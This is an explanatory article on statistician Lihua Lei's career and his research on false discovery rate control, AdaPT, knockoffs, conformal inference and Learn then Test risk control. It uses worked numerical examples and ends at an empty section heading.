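# Lihua Lei: a statistician's career and research, from Berkeley to Stanford

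## Education, appointments and the questions behind the work

Lihua Lei is a statistician and econometrician, and an associate professor of economics at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business. He studies statistical inference, the part of statistics that quantifies the error rates and uncertainty of conclusions drawn from data. Much of his work examines how using a machine-learning model in an analysis affects those error rates. He has published on multiple testing (testing many hypotheses at once), conformal inference (a way to turn any model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability), and causal inference and econometrics, where the task is often to estimate the effect of a treatment or policy.

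Lihua Lei is easy to confuse with Jing Lei, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works on conformal prediction. Both had Peter Bickel as a doctoral adviser at Berkeley. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Jing Lei* page, Jing Lei finished the PhD in May 2010, nine years before Lihua Lei.

### From Peking University to Stanford

Lei earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and statistics from Peking University in 2014 and completed another in economics between 2011 and 2014, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Lihua Lei*. His main post is now in economics, and he has a secondary appointment in statistics.

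He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where he finished a PhD in statistics in 2019 under two advisers from rather different traditions. Peter Bickel is a mathematical statistician who built much of the theory of semiparametric models, which specify the part of a problem the researcher cares about and leave the rest open. Michael Jordan did much to put machine learning on statistical foundations, above all through graphical models, which represent how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. At Berkeley, Lei worked on causal inference, multiple testing, the analysis of networks, and stochastic optimisation (fitting a model step by step on random portions of the data). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry on Lei lists his dissertation as *Modern Statistical Inference for Classical Statistical Problems*.

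Lei then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's statistics department, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *Compound Selection Decisions*. His mentor there was Emmanuel Candès, who is known for compressed sensing, the theory of how to reconstruct a signal or image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. The BBVA Foundation lists a 2017 MacArthur fellowship and the Alan T. Waterman Award among Candès's honours. Lei's biography for a March 2021 talk at the clothing company Stitch Fix, on *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2021), described his aim in this period as rigorous methods for "uncertainty quantification in applications involving complicated decision-making processes". Uncertainty quantification means stating how far off each prediction may be.

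On February 3, 2022, while a postdoc looking for a faculty post, Lei gave the talk *What Can Conformal Inference Offer To Statistics?* (2022) at the University of Chicago, where the data science institute, the computer science department and the statistics department were jointly considering him as a candidate. He stayed at Stanford, joining the Graduate School of Business as an assistant professor. The school named him a Fletcher Jones Faculty Scholar for 2023–24. He was promoted to associate professor in 2026; the school still listed him as an assistant professor on March 4 and had changed the title by August. He is also an associate professor of statistics by courtesy (a secondary affiliation) and a center fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

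His courses for 2026–27 are Data and Decisions, which he has taught every year since 2023–24, and one on emerging topics in econometrics. Stanford University's *Lihua Lei* lists him as adviser on five doctoral dissertations, co-adviser on two more, and sponsor of one postdoctoral researcher.

### The trouble with a thousand tests

A simple calculation illustrates the problem behind much of this research. Suppose a company tries 1,000 changes to its website, none of which affects sales, and runs a statistical test on each one. Each change has a null hypothesis, the claim that the change has no effect on sales, and here all 1,000 are true. Each test produces a p-value, a number that, when the null hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level *u* with probability at most *u*. In symbols, P(*p* ≤ *u*) ≤ *u* for every *u* between 0 and 1.

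An analyst who announces a finding whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less has up to a 5% chance of a false finding each time she tests a useless change. In 1,000 such tests, about 50 useless changes will look like successes. That average does not depend on how the tests relate to one another. If they are independent, the number of false findings will usually be between 36 and 64.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false finding among all the hypotheses tested. With independent tests, the chance of making none here is 0.95^1,000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the FWER is practically 1. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a change counts as a finding only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The expected number of false findings is then at most 0.05. The probability of at least one false finding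 can't exceed that expected number, so the FWER is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

The Bonferroni correction makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes do raise sales, each by an amount that an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. At the Bonferroni level, the same test detects such a change only about 8% of the time, so the company would find roughly 8 of the 100 changes that work, instead of about 80.

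The false discovery rate (FDR) is a less strict standard. It is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings, with the share counted as zero if there are none. In the example with 100 real effects, testing everything at the 5% level gives about 80 true findings and 45 false ones (5% of the 900 changes that do nothing), so about 36% of the list is wrong. A procedure that holds the FDR at 10% would reduce that share to a tenth or less on average over many repetitions, though it may be higher in any single run. A company that can cheaply retest each apparent success might accept this, but a regulator who must decide on one drug probably would not. The two error rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because any finding then makes the false share 100%.

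All of this assumes the p-values are correct, but many p-values in practice are only approximately right. Their defining property holds only in the limit as the sample size grows, which statisticians call an asymptotic guarantee. A finite-sample guarantee holds at the actual sample size.

The difference is large when there are many tests. Suppose each of the 1,000 tests uses ten observations from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The analyst estimates the spread from the same ten observations and reads the p-value off the normal curve, which is a good approximation in large samples. At the Bonferroni level of 0.00005, each test's real probability of a false finding is about 0.0018, or about 37 times the intended level. If all 1,000 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is about 84%, while the analyst believes it is 5%. The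 correction itself is sound. The error arises because the normal approximation is poor far out in the tail of the distribution, and a strict correction relies on p-values from that region.

Student's *t*-distribution, a textbook remedy more than a century old, fixes this case, but only if the data follow a bell curve. Lei and Bickel developed a test that needs a weaker assumption, which Lei lists in the slides for his job talk, *What Can Conformal Inference Offer to Statistics?* (2021). It applies to linear models, which describe an outcome as a weighted sum of measured characteristics plus an error. The test is valid in finite samples as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint probabilities unchanged.

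The simplest arguments from exchangeability work by ranking. If the null hypothesis makes twenty arrangements of the data equally likely, the chance that the observed one gives the single most extreme result is at most one in twenty. This holds for any sample size and doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve. A linear model needs more care because the other characteristics in the sum mean that the data can't simply be reshuffled.

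### Free exploration and strict confirmation

Statisticians distinguish confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher fixes the hypothesis and the test before looking at the data, from exploratory analysis, in which the researcher tries several models and follows whatever seems interesting. Most ideas come from exploration, but it invalidates the usual error rates.

In the website example, suppose the analyst looks through the 1,000 useless changes and reports only the most striking one. If the tests are independent, the smallest of the 1,000 p-values will typically be about 0.0007 by chance alone. A p-value that small would be strong evidence that the change works if the company had chosen that change in advance, but not when it was picked as the best of 1,000. Machine learning makes the problem worse because a flexible model can search far more possibilities than a person could, often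 without leaving a usable record of the ones it rejected.

Lei's stated theme addresses this conflict. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Lihua Lei* describes the theme as "preserving the statistical rigor of confirmatory analysis" without giving up the "freewheeling nature" of exploration. It also describes machine learning and statistical reasoning as strengthening each other.

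One easy way to explore data freely and still run a valid test is to explore one half and test the findings on the other. But the final test then uses only half the observations, and two analysts who split the data differently may reach different conclusions. Several of Lei's papers aim for a better tradeoff by letting a model or a person guide the search, within a procedure that controls the error rate even if the guidance is poor. Lei has done this with William Fithian for long lists of hypotheses and with Candès for the predictions of arbitrary models. His work with Guido Imbens takes a similarly cautious approach to economic data that follow the same units over time. In the most successful cases, a bad model leads to fewer discoveries or less precision, but the error guarantee still holds.

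In the job talk, Lei stated a broader long-term career goal, "principles for inference under misspecification". A model is misspecified when none of its possible settings matches the way the data arose, as is normal for models in social science and medicine. Lei closed the talk with "All models are wrong, but we can make them safe and useful!", a variation on the statistician George Box's famous remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

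One project he listed under that goal, with Bickel, Liza Levina and others, is about finding communities in a network when the usual model is false. That model sorts the members of a network into groups and assumes that the chance of a link between two members depends only on their groups, which is not true of real friendships or citations. Another project, with the statistician Peng Ding, concerns randomised experiments in which the analyst uses a regression to adjust for differences between the people in the treatment and control groups. Lei called the approach model-free, since its conclusions are valid because of the random assignment, even if the regression model is wrong.

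Model-free methods still need assumptions. In most of these projects, knowledge of how the data came about takes the place of a model. An experimenter who assigned treatments by a coin toss knows the treatment probabilities exactly, but a researcher who only observes which patients received a drug has to estimate them, which weakens the guarantee. Lei made this distinction explicit in the Chicago talk, which dealt with outcomes that researchers can observe for only some people. If they know the mechanism that determines whose outcomes are missing, his methods have a finite-sample guarantee, whatever the distribution of the outcomes and however inaccurate the prediction algorithm. If they have to estimate that mechanism, the guarantee becomes approximate and depends on estimating either the mechanism or the outcomes well.

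Lei also works on problems where the goal is not an error rate. On December 3, 2025, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Past Events*, he spoke there about choosing among many units using noisy estimates, as a government might when it picks neighbourhoods that offer children good economic prospects. Each unit *i* has an unknown true value μ*ᵢ* and a known cost *Kᵢ*, and the decision-maker sees only an estimate of the value, with normally distributed noise of known size. The aim is to select the set of units with the largest total of μ*ᵢ* − *Kᵢ*.

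Selecting every unit whose estimate exceeds its cost has the same problem as reporting the smallest of a thousand p-values, because the units that look best do so partly by chance. ASSURE, the method Lei presented, computes a nearly unbiased estimate of the gain from each rule in a set of possible selection rules, and the decision-maker adopts the rule with the highest estimate. Besides the choice of neighbourhoods, applications include identifying firms that discriminate and deciding which results of online experiments to act on. The guarantee here is asymptotic. As the number of units grows, the chosen rule does no worse than the best rule in the set, which nobody could identify without knowing the true values.

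## Multiple testing: finding many effects without too many false ones

Lei's main collaborator on multiple testing is William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley. Their work starts from the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure of 1995, the most widely used method for controlling the false discovery rate. To apply it to *m* hypotheses with a target rate α, an analyst finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest p-value is at most α*r*/*m*, then reports the *r* hypotheses with the smallest p-values as findings.

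With 1,000 hypotheses and a 10% target, BH can report a single finding only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, but it can report fifty if the fiftieth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005. Even if all 1,000 null hypotheses were true, only about five p-values would fall that low by chance, a tenth of the fifty. In the website example with 100 useful changes, if the tests are independent, BH at a 10% target would find about 47 of the useful changes and four or five useless ones. The Bonferroni correction would find about 8 useful ones.

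BH uses only the p-values. Lei and Fithian (2016) point out in *AdaPT* that this is nearly optimal when nothing distinguishes the hypotheses in advance and almost all the nulls are true. But researchers usually know more. A geneticist may know which genes responded to a higher dose of the same drug, or how much data each test is based on. AdaPT, short for adaptive p-value thresholding, uses such side information to set more lenient p-value thresholds for some hypotheses than for others.

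### How AdaPT estimates the false findings

Write *x* for the side information about a hypothesis. The analyst proposes a threshold *s*(*x*) that can differ from one hypothesis to the next, perhaps 0.05 for promising genes and 0.001 for the rest. She then needs two counts. *R* is the number of p-values at or below *s*(*x*), which are the candidate findings, and *A* is the number at or above 1 − *s*(*x*), in a mirror-image region near 1. Her estimate of the false discovery proportion, the share of false findings on the current list, is

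(1 + *A*) / max(*R*, 1).

In the paper's illustration, *A* = 4 and *R* = 11, so the estimate is 5/11, or about 0.45. That is above a 10% target, so the analyst must lower the threshold for at least some hypotheses and count again. Suppose the new threshold leaves *A* = 0 and *R* = 10. The estimate is then 1/10 = 0.10, so she stops and reports the ten findings. If the estimate never falls to the target, she reports nothing.

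The mirror count works because, when a null hypothesis is true and its p-value is uniform (equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1), the p-value is as likely to be at or below *s*(*x*) as at or above 1 − *s*(*x*). The number of true nulls in the lower region, *V*, which is the number of false findings, should therefore be about equal to the number in the upper region, *U*. The analyst can't observe *U*, but *A* is at least as large because it also includes any real effects with large p-values.

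The added 1 makes the guarantee hold in finite samples. When the analyst stops, (1 + *A*)/*R* is at most α, so the true share of false findings, *V*/*R*, is at most α times *V*/(1 + *U*). The average share is therefore at most α if *V*/(1 + *U*) averages at most 1. With two true nulls, each as likely to be low as high, this ratio is 2 a quarter of the time, 1/2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. With *n* true nulls, the average is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is below 1.

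### Hiding half of each p-value

This argument would fail if the analyst could see all the p-values while choosing the threshold, because she could keep it high where the p-values are small. AdaPT therefore shows her only two possible values for each small or large p-value. If a p-value is 0.01, she learns that it is either 0.01 or 0.99. She sees the true value only after she has lowered the threshold for that hypothesis below 0.01. Thresholds can never rise, so the hypothesis can no longer become a finding.

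For a true null with a uniform p-value, the two values in the pair are equally likely to be the real one, so no learning method, however flexible, can steer the threshold towards nulls whose p-values are small by luck. A real effect is much more likely to produce a p-value of 0.01 than 0.99, so a cluster of such pairs still indicates where the effects are. The analyst can use a neural network, change models halfway or follow a hunch, and she doesn't have to describe her rule or even fully understand it. Lei and Fithian write that she can "overfit away" without losing control of the FDR.

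*Masking* means withholding part of the data during learning and using it afterwards for testing. *Power of masking methods for adaptive testing in a multivariate normal means* (2026) describes it as one of the most prevalent ways to avoid using the same data twice, and treats sample splitting as one form of it. AdaPT loses less information than sample splitting because it reveals most of the hidden information as it runs. Chao and Fithian (2021) note in *AdaPT-GMM* that fewer than (1 + α)*R* p-values remain hidden by the end.

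The number of findings still depends on choosing good thresholds. Lei and Fithian show that the best thresholds cut off every hypothesis at the same local false discovery rate. This rate is the probability that a hypothesis is null, given its p-value and side information. Their software estimates this probability with a model and, at each step, drops the hidden hypothesis that looks most likely to be null.

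### Results on gene data

The paper applies AdaPT to five real datasets. One measures the activity of 22,283 genes in breast cancer cells treated with estrogen, and the task is to identify the genes that respond to a low dose. BH selects none because the low-dose p-values are too weak. AdaPT, using a ranking of the genes by their response to a higher dose as side information, selects more genes than each of the twelve competing methods at every target level.

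*adapt demo*, the demonstration page for the authors' adaptMT software, gives exact counts for the 5,000 top-ranked genes. AdaPT reports 1,582 genes at a 10% target, 909 at 5% and 224 at 2%. The first count implies that 157 p-values lay in the mirror region, since (1 + 157)/1,582 is just under 0.10.

A flexible model could produce such numbers by overfitting, so Lei and Fithian shuffled the ranking at random 100 times. The advantage disappeared, and AdaPT found about as many genes as a version that used a single threshold for all genes. This is good evidence that the extra findings came from the ranking.

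Later comparisons by other researchers mostly favour AdaPT. On a dataset of airway muscle cells, *A General Framework for Multiple Testing via E-value Aggregation and Data-Dependent Weighting* (2023) reports that AdaPT made 6,053 findings in 18,028 tests at a 10% target, more than any other method it tried. But in the paper's simulations, AdaPT found fewer effects than plain BH when only about 3% of the hypotheses were real effects and the side information was weak. AdaPT can also be slow. *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing* (Zhang, Xia and Zou, 2019) reports that AdaPT took about 15 hours on 300,000 pairs of genes and genetic variants, while the paper's own method took less than 20 minutes and found slightly more.

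### What AdaPT requires

AdaPT has trouble with rare effects because the added 1 keeps the estimate from falling below 1/*R*. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017) observed in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* that AdaPT therefore reports either no findings or at least ten at a 10% target. At 1% the minimum is 100, even if a handful of p-values are exactly zero. Ignatiadis and Huber also noted that AdaPT loses almost all its power when many null p-values are close to 1, because these inflate the mirror count.

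Chao and Fithian fixed both problems by moving and stretching the mirror region. In one of their examples, the mirror region is three times as wide as the region of candidate findings and stops at 0.9, so 0.01 is paired with 0.87 and p-values above 0.9 don't count. Dividing the mirror count by three lowers the minimum number of findings at a 10% target from ten to four.

They also raise the objection that AdaPT may give the researcher too much freedom. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis can hold its threshold at 0.5 throughout, and will then report it almost half the time even if it is false, provided the list isn't empty. The FDR guarantee still holds because it covers the list as a whole, but it gives little protection to a reader who cares about one particular entry.

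The theorem's main limitation is its assumptions. The null p-values must be independent of one another and of the p-values of the real effects. They must also be uniform or "mirror-conservative", meaning that for any range between 0 and 0.5, a null p-value is at least as likely to fall in that range's mirror image about 0.5 as in the range itself. Most standard tests satisfy this, but a valid p-value may not. For example, a p-value that equals 0.1 with probability 10% and equals 1 otherwise is valid by the usual definition, but it isn't mirror-conservative because it never equals 0.9, the mirror image of 0.1.

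Independence is the harder condition to meet. If one laboratory error lowers the p-values of a group of neighbouring genes, the model will rate the group as promising, and AdaPT will treat the error as a signal. Lei and Fithian said that the unmodified procedure doesn't control the FDR in finite samples when p-values are dependent.

### Conditional calibration

BH has a similar but milder weakness. Its guarantee covers independent p-values and some kinds of positive dependence, but not two-sided tests with correlated test statistics. A known correction works under any dependence by dividing the target false discovery rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For 1,000 tests that sum is about 7.5, so an analyst who wants a rate of 10% has to run BH at about 1.3%. Most analysts skip the correction and hope BH still controls the rate, according to *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control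 under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020).

Their alternative first splits the FDR into one contribution per true null hypothesis. A null contributes 1/*R* when it appears on a list of *R* findings and zero otherwise. If each contribution averages at most α/*m*, the FDR is at most α. BH achieves this automatically when the tests are independent. Under dependence, Fithian and Lei adjust the threshold for each hypothesis separately until its contribution is small enough.

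To do so they must calculate the contribution, which seems to depend on the unknown sizes of all the other effects. They avoid this problem by conditioning, or holding part of the data fixed. Take two normally distributed test statistics, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, each with variance 1 and with known correlation ρ. The quantity *S* = *Z*₂ − ρ*Z*₁ is independent of *Z*₁. With *S* fixed and the first null true, a computer can calculate the contribution without knowing the size of the second effect. It goes through every value that *Z*₁ might have taken, reconstructs *Z*₂ as *S* + ρ*Z*₁, reruns the procedure each time and averages the results.

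Applying this to BH gives the dependence-adjusted BH procedure, or dBH. It has a finite-sample guarantee and, under positive dependence, always makes at least as many findings as BH. The calculation uses a guess at the final number of findings, and if the actual number is smaller, the procedure may have to remove some findings at random. It also requires at least partial knowledge of how the tests depend on one another, which can be obtained from the data in a linear model with normal errors but not for an arbitrary collection of p-values. dBH doesn't remove AdaPT's independence condition.

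### Calibrated knockoffs

Conditional calibration also improved the knockoff filter, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015 to find the variables that matter in a regression. The analyst builds a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each variable and uses a learning algorithm to rank originals and copies together. If a variable has no effect, it and its copy are equally likely to rank higher. Copies that rank above their originals are used in the same way as AdaPT's large p-values, and the estimate has the same form, including the added 1. The knockoff filter therefore has the same minimum of 1/α findings.

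In *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) illustrate the problem with a simulated company that runs 200 clinical trials. Each trial compares five drugs with one untreated control group, and only ten of the 1,000 drugs work. Suppose four drugs in a trial look harmful and the fifth looks neutral. Since most drugs do nothing, the control patients probably did unusually well, which means the fifth drug probably helps. Knockoffs can use this reasoning through the learning algorithm, but BH does not, because it tests each drug against the control group. At a 20% target, knockoffs need at least five findings to report any, and they far outperform BH. At 5%, they need at least twenty, and because only ten drugs work, they find almost nothing.

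Calibrated knockoffs keep every finding of the original knockoff method and add a fallback test for the variables it left out. When knockoffs find nothing, they also make no false findings, so most of the permitted error rate goes unused. Conditional calibration determines how lenient each fallback test can be without exceeding that rate. In the drug example with a 5% target, about 99% of the permitted error rate was available to the fallback tests, and the new method outperformed both BH and knockoffs.

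The method takes more computing time than knockoffs, usually by a small multiple. The gain may also be limited when the variables are so closely related that their copies nearly duplicate them. The paper appeared in *The Annals of Statistics* in October 2025, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

### Doctoral work with Bickel and Jordan

In their main form, calibrated knockoffs assume a linear model with normally distributed errors. The test in Lei and Bickel (2019), *An Assumption-Free Exact Test For Fixed-Design Linear Models With Exchangeable Errors*, needs only exchangeable errors, but it handles the simpler task of testing a single hypothesis. It compares weighted sums of the outcomes, which avoids reshuffling the data.

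Suppose a researcher wants to test at the 5% level whether schooling affects wages, adjusting for ten other characteristics. She computes twenty weighted sums of the wages. She chooses the weights so that the ten other characteristics contribute the same amount to every sum and cancel when she compares the sums. Each set of weights is also a shifted version of the first. With six people and three sums, the weights could be (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*), (*c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, *a*, *b*) and (*e*, *f*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*).

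If schooling has no effect, the sums differ only because of the errors. The ranking argument then applies, and the first sum is farthest from the median at most one time in twenty. Among the weights that satisfy both conditions, the researcher picks those that would separate the first sum from the others if schooling did have an effect.

Such weights are certain to exist only if the number of observations divided by the number of other characteristics exceeds 1/α − 1, which is 19 at the 5% level. With ten other characteristics, the test needs at least 191 people, or 209 for the construction Lei and Bickel use to give it power. At the 1% level, the minimum of 191 rises to 991. Samples of these sizes are common in social science, but Lei and Bickel concede that the requirement is too strict for genetics, where variables often outnumber observations.

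In simulations the test was about as powerful as existing ones, and Lei and Bickel present it as another option, without claiming that it is better. Exchangeability can fail too, for instance if wages vary more among people with more schooling. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) discusses the test along with several other recent permutation methods and extends this kind of test beyond exchangeable errors.

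Lei worked with Jordan on fitting models to large datasets. *Less than a Single Pass* (2016) introduces SCSG, an optimisation method whose computation doesn't grow with the size of the dataset when a rough answer is enough. *On the Adaptivity of Stochastic Gradient-Based Optimization* (2019) analyses a version that users don't have to retune for each level of accuracy.

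## Conformal inference and risk control: guarantees for any prediction model

Conformal inference, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators introduced, controls how often a model's prediction sets miss the true answer, whereas AdaPT controls the errors in a list of findings. Lei took up conformal inference as a postdoc with Candès. The most widely used version, split conformal inference, needs a trained model and some calibration data, which are labelled cases held out from training and used to set or check the model's error rate.

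### Split conformal inference

Suppose a restaurant has a model that predicts delivery times, and it wants to give each customer a range that will be right 90% of the time. It takes 19 past orders that weren't used to build the model and records how far off each prediction was. The two largest errors are 12 and 9 minutes. The restaurant uses the second largest as its margin, so a prediction of 30 minutes becomes a range of 21 to 39 minutes.

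The next order makes twenty in all. If the twenty are exchangeable, the new order's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the two largest of the twenty, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%. Lei and Bickel used the same ranking argument for their test in linear models.

With *n* calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the *k*th smallest calibration error, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. The coverage, or probability that the range contains the truth, is then at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1) (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%. A bad model's ranges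 are still valid, but its large calibration errors may make them too wide to be useful.

The argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the 19 orders came from dry evenings and the new one comes during a snowstorm, its error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking. The coverage is also an average over all orders. If a fifth of orders come at weekends, the ranges could be right for 99% of weekday orders and only 54% of weekend orders, and still be right for 90% overall.

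### Outcomes that nobody observed

Predicting the effect of a medical treatment is harder. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without it, and nobody can observe both. The unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual. Estimates of average effects may hide large differences between patients. Lei and Candès give the example of a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse.

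Their solution is a conformal interval for the missing outcome. If a treated patient's blood pressure is 130 and the interval for the untreated outcome runs from 135 to 155, the drug lowered the pressure by 5 to 25 points.

Only treated people can serve as calibration cases for the outcome under treatment, and they may be older or sicker than untreated people. To correct for this difference, the method uses the propensity score, which is the probability that a person receives the treatment given their observed characteristics. Suppose half of a population is old and half is young, and doctors treat 80% of the old and 20% of the young. Of 100 treated calibration cases, about 80 will then be old.

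Lei and Candès weight each case by 1/*e*, where *e* is its propensity score, so an old patient counts 1.25 times and a young one 5 times. The 80 old patients then have a total weight of 100, and so do the 20 young ones, which restores the even mix of the whole population. To predict what treatment would have done for untreated patients, they use the weight (1 − *e*)/*e* instead. The old patients' total weight becomes 20 and the young patients' 80, which matches the mix among the untreated.

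A 95% interval then uses the smallest margin that covers errors carrying at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which is assigned to an infinite error because the true error is unknown. With the first set of weights and 100 calibration cases, a new young patient's weight is about 2.4% of the total. With only 20 cases in the same proportions, it would be about 11%, so no finite margin could cover 95% of the weight and the interval would include every possible value.

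Lei and Candès apply this weighting to intervals that are wider for patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. They train a model to estimate a low and a high quantile of the outcome for each patient, such as the values that 2.5% and 97.5% of similar patients would fall below. The calibration step then widens or narrows the interval between these two estimates.

### Randomised experiments and observational data

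In a randomised experiment where everyone takes the treatment they are assigned, the researcher knows the propensity scores, so the intervals have the finite-sample guarantee that Lei described in the Chicago talk. If every participant has the same chance of treatment, all the weights are equal and ordinary split conformal inference is enough. The weights matter when the experimenter deliberately treats, say, a larger share of women than of men.

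With observational data, the researcher has to estimate the propensity scores, and the guarantee becomes "doubly robust", meaning that coverage approaches at least the target as the sample grows if either the propensity scores or the outcome quantiles are accurate. If the propensity scores are accurate, the weights correct the mix of patients and calibration makes up for a bad outcome model. If the quantiles are accurate instead, the interval already has the correct coverage before calibration, so the weights hardly matter.

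This double protection assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which data can't confirm. If doctors withhold a drug from patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty, the intervals can be wrong even if both models fit the recorded data perfectly. Lei and Candès call the assumption strong but say it is a common starting point.

They tested the method on simulated data, where both outcomes are known, with a 95% target. Across the eight scenarios, patients had 10 or 100 characteristics, the characteristics were independent or correlated, and the random variation in the outcome was constant or differed from patient to patient. Each scenario used 100 datasets of 1,000 people, and the method had to estimate the propensity scores.

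The conformal intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage in all eight scenarios, with each of three learning algorithms. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that combines many small decision trees, also did well when the variation was the same for all patients, and gave the shortest intervals. When the variation differed between patients, BART's coverage fell below the target, especially if the patients' characteristics were correlated. Using BART as the model inside the conformal method corrected the low coverage.

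Two other competing methods, Causal Forest and X-learner, covered individual effects poorly, but that comparison isn't quite fair because their intervals are for the average effect among people with the same characteristics, which varies less than the effect on one person. More seriously, their intervals also missed this average too often in every scenario, even though the outcome depended on only two of the characteristics.

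For a new patient, neither outcome is available. Subtracting an interval for one outcome from an interval for the other gives a valid but wide interval for the difference. Lei and Candès also propose computing intervals for people in the study and training a second model to extend them to new people. In simulations based on a large trial of a behavioural intervention, the simplest version reached the target coverage with much shorter intervals, although it has no guarantee. When they applied it to the trial-based dataset, no interval was entirely above zero until they lowered the confidence level to about 75%, so valid intervals for individuals may be too wide for deciding whom to treat.

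Ge, Li and Zhao (2026) extended this work to choices among several treatments in *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments*. With more treatments, estimated propensity scores are more likely to be close to zero, which gives a few patients enormous weights. Ge and colleagues avoid these weights by directly estimating how much more common each kind of patient is in one treatment group than in another. Their prediction sets can also have gaps, which helps when patients tend to do either very well or very badly. In simulations, coverage was close to the target, and the sets were shorter than standard intervals for outcomes of this kind. Ge and colleagues still assume that no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome.

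### Learn then Test

Coverage counts every miss equally, but many applications need a different measure of error. A surgeon, for example, may care what share of a tumour a model fails to outline. Bates, Angelopoulos, Lei, Jitendra Malik and Jordan developed a form of risk control for such cases in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). Risk control means choosing a model's settings so that the risk, a specified average loss, stays below a limit with high probability.

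That method requires the risk to be monotone, meaning that moving a setting in one direction never increases the risk. The tumour example meets this requirement because a larger outline can't miss more of the tumour. A single boundary then separates safe settings from unsafe ones, and the method only has to locate it.

Other risks have no such boundary. Suppose a model gives a photograph two labels, "dog" with a score of 0.9 and "cat" with a score of 0.8, and only "cat" is correct. If the program shows labels that score above 0.75, half of them are false. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes "cat", and the false share rises to 100%.

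*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removed the requirement by treating the choice of a setting as a multiple testing problem. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei first posted the paper in 2021, and the journal version appeared in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025).

The user picks a limit α for the risk, an error probability δ and a list of candidate settings. Each setting λ gets the null hypothesis that its risk *R*(λ) exceeds α. The calibration data give a p-value for each hypothesis, and a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at δ decides which hypotheses to reject. Rejecting one certifies that setting as safe. A false finding here is an unsafe setting that gets a certificate, so

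P(*R*(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee holds at the actual sample size, for any model and any data distribution, provided the calibration cases are independent draws from the population where the model will operate and the p-values are valid at that sample size. Because the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the user can choose whichever performs best, even using the same data again. Controlling the false discovery rate would not be strict enough, since the user might pick the one bad setting on a mostly good list. The method also handles several settings and several risks together.

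### An example with 100 cases

A hospital wants a model to read routine scans and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist. An error is a scan that the model misreads and doesn't pass on. The hospital wants the error rate to be at most 10%, with 90% confidence, so α = δ = 0.10. It tries three confidence thresholds, from the most cautious to the least, on 100 calibration scans.

| Setting | Errors in 100 | p-value | Fixed-sequence testing (limit 0.10) | Bonferroni (limit 0.033) |
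|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 3 | 0.008 | Certified | Certified |
| Middle | 5 | 0.058 | Certified | Not certified |
| Least cautious | 6 | 0.117 | Not certified | Not certified |

Each p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 10%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.10 among three tests and certifies only the first setting. Fixed-sequence testing runs the tests in an order chosen in advance, uses the full 0.10 for each, and stops at the first failure. It certifies the first two settings, so the hospital can use the middle one and send fewer scans to the radiologist.

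Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for testing several settings, because the first mistake can only happen at the first unsafe setting in the order. That setting passes its test with probability at most δ, and if it fails, the testing stops. The hospital must choose the order before it looks at the calibration data. A poor order doesn't affect the guarantee, but if the first setting fails, the hospital is left with no approved setting.

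The third setting failed even though it made errors on only 6% of the scans, well below the limit. With a true error rate of 10%, six or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, which is too often for 90% confidence. The general-purpose p-value formula that Angelopoulos and Bates use to introduce the method works for any loss between 0 and 1, but here it gives 0.375 even for the first setting, so it would certify none of the settings.

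Most of the paper's experiments used image models of the time. One used photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection with 80 kinds of object, and limited the average share of false labels to 20% (α = 0.2, δ = 0.1). In each of 100 random splits, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 images to calibrate the threshold and 1,000 to check it. At a looser limit of 50%, the median photograph received six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni.

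Another experiment, on small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, limited two risks at once. Over 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1, about 10% of calibrations produced settings that broke the limits. This is the highest rate the guarantee permits, so the method was no more cautious than necessary.

### A use on language models

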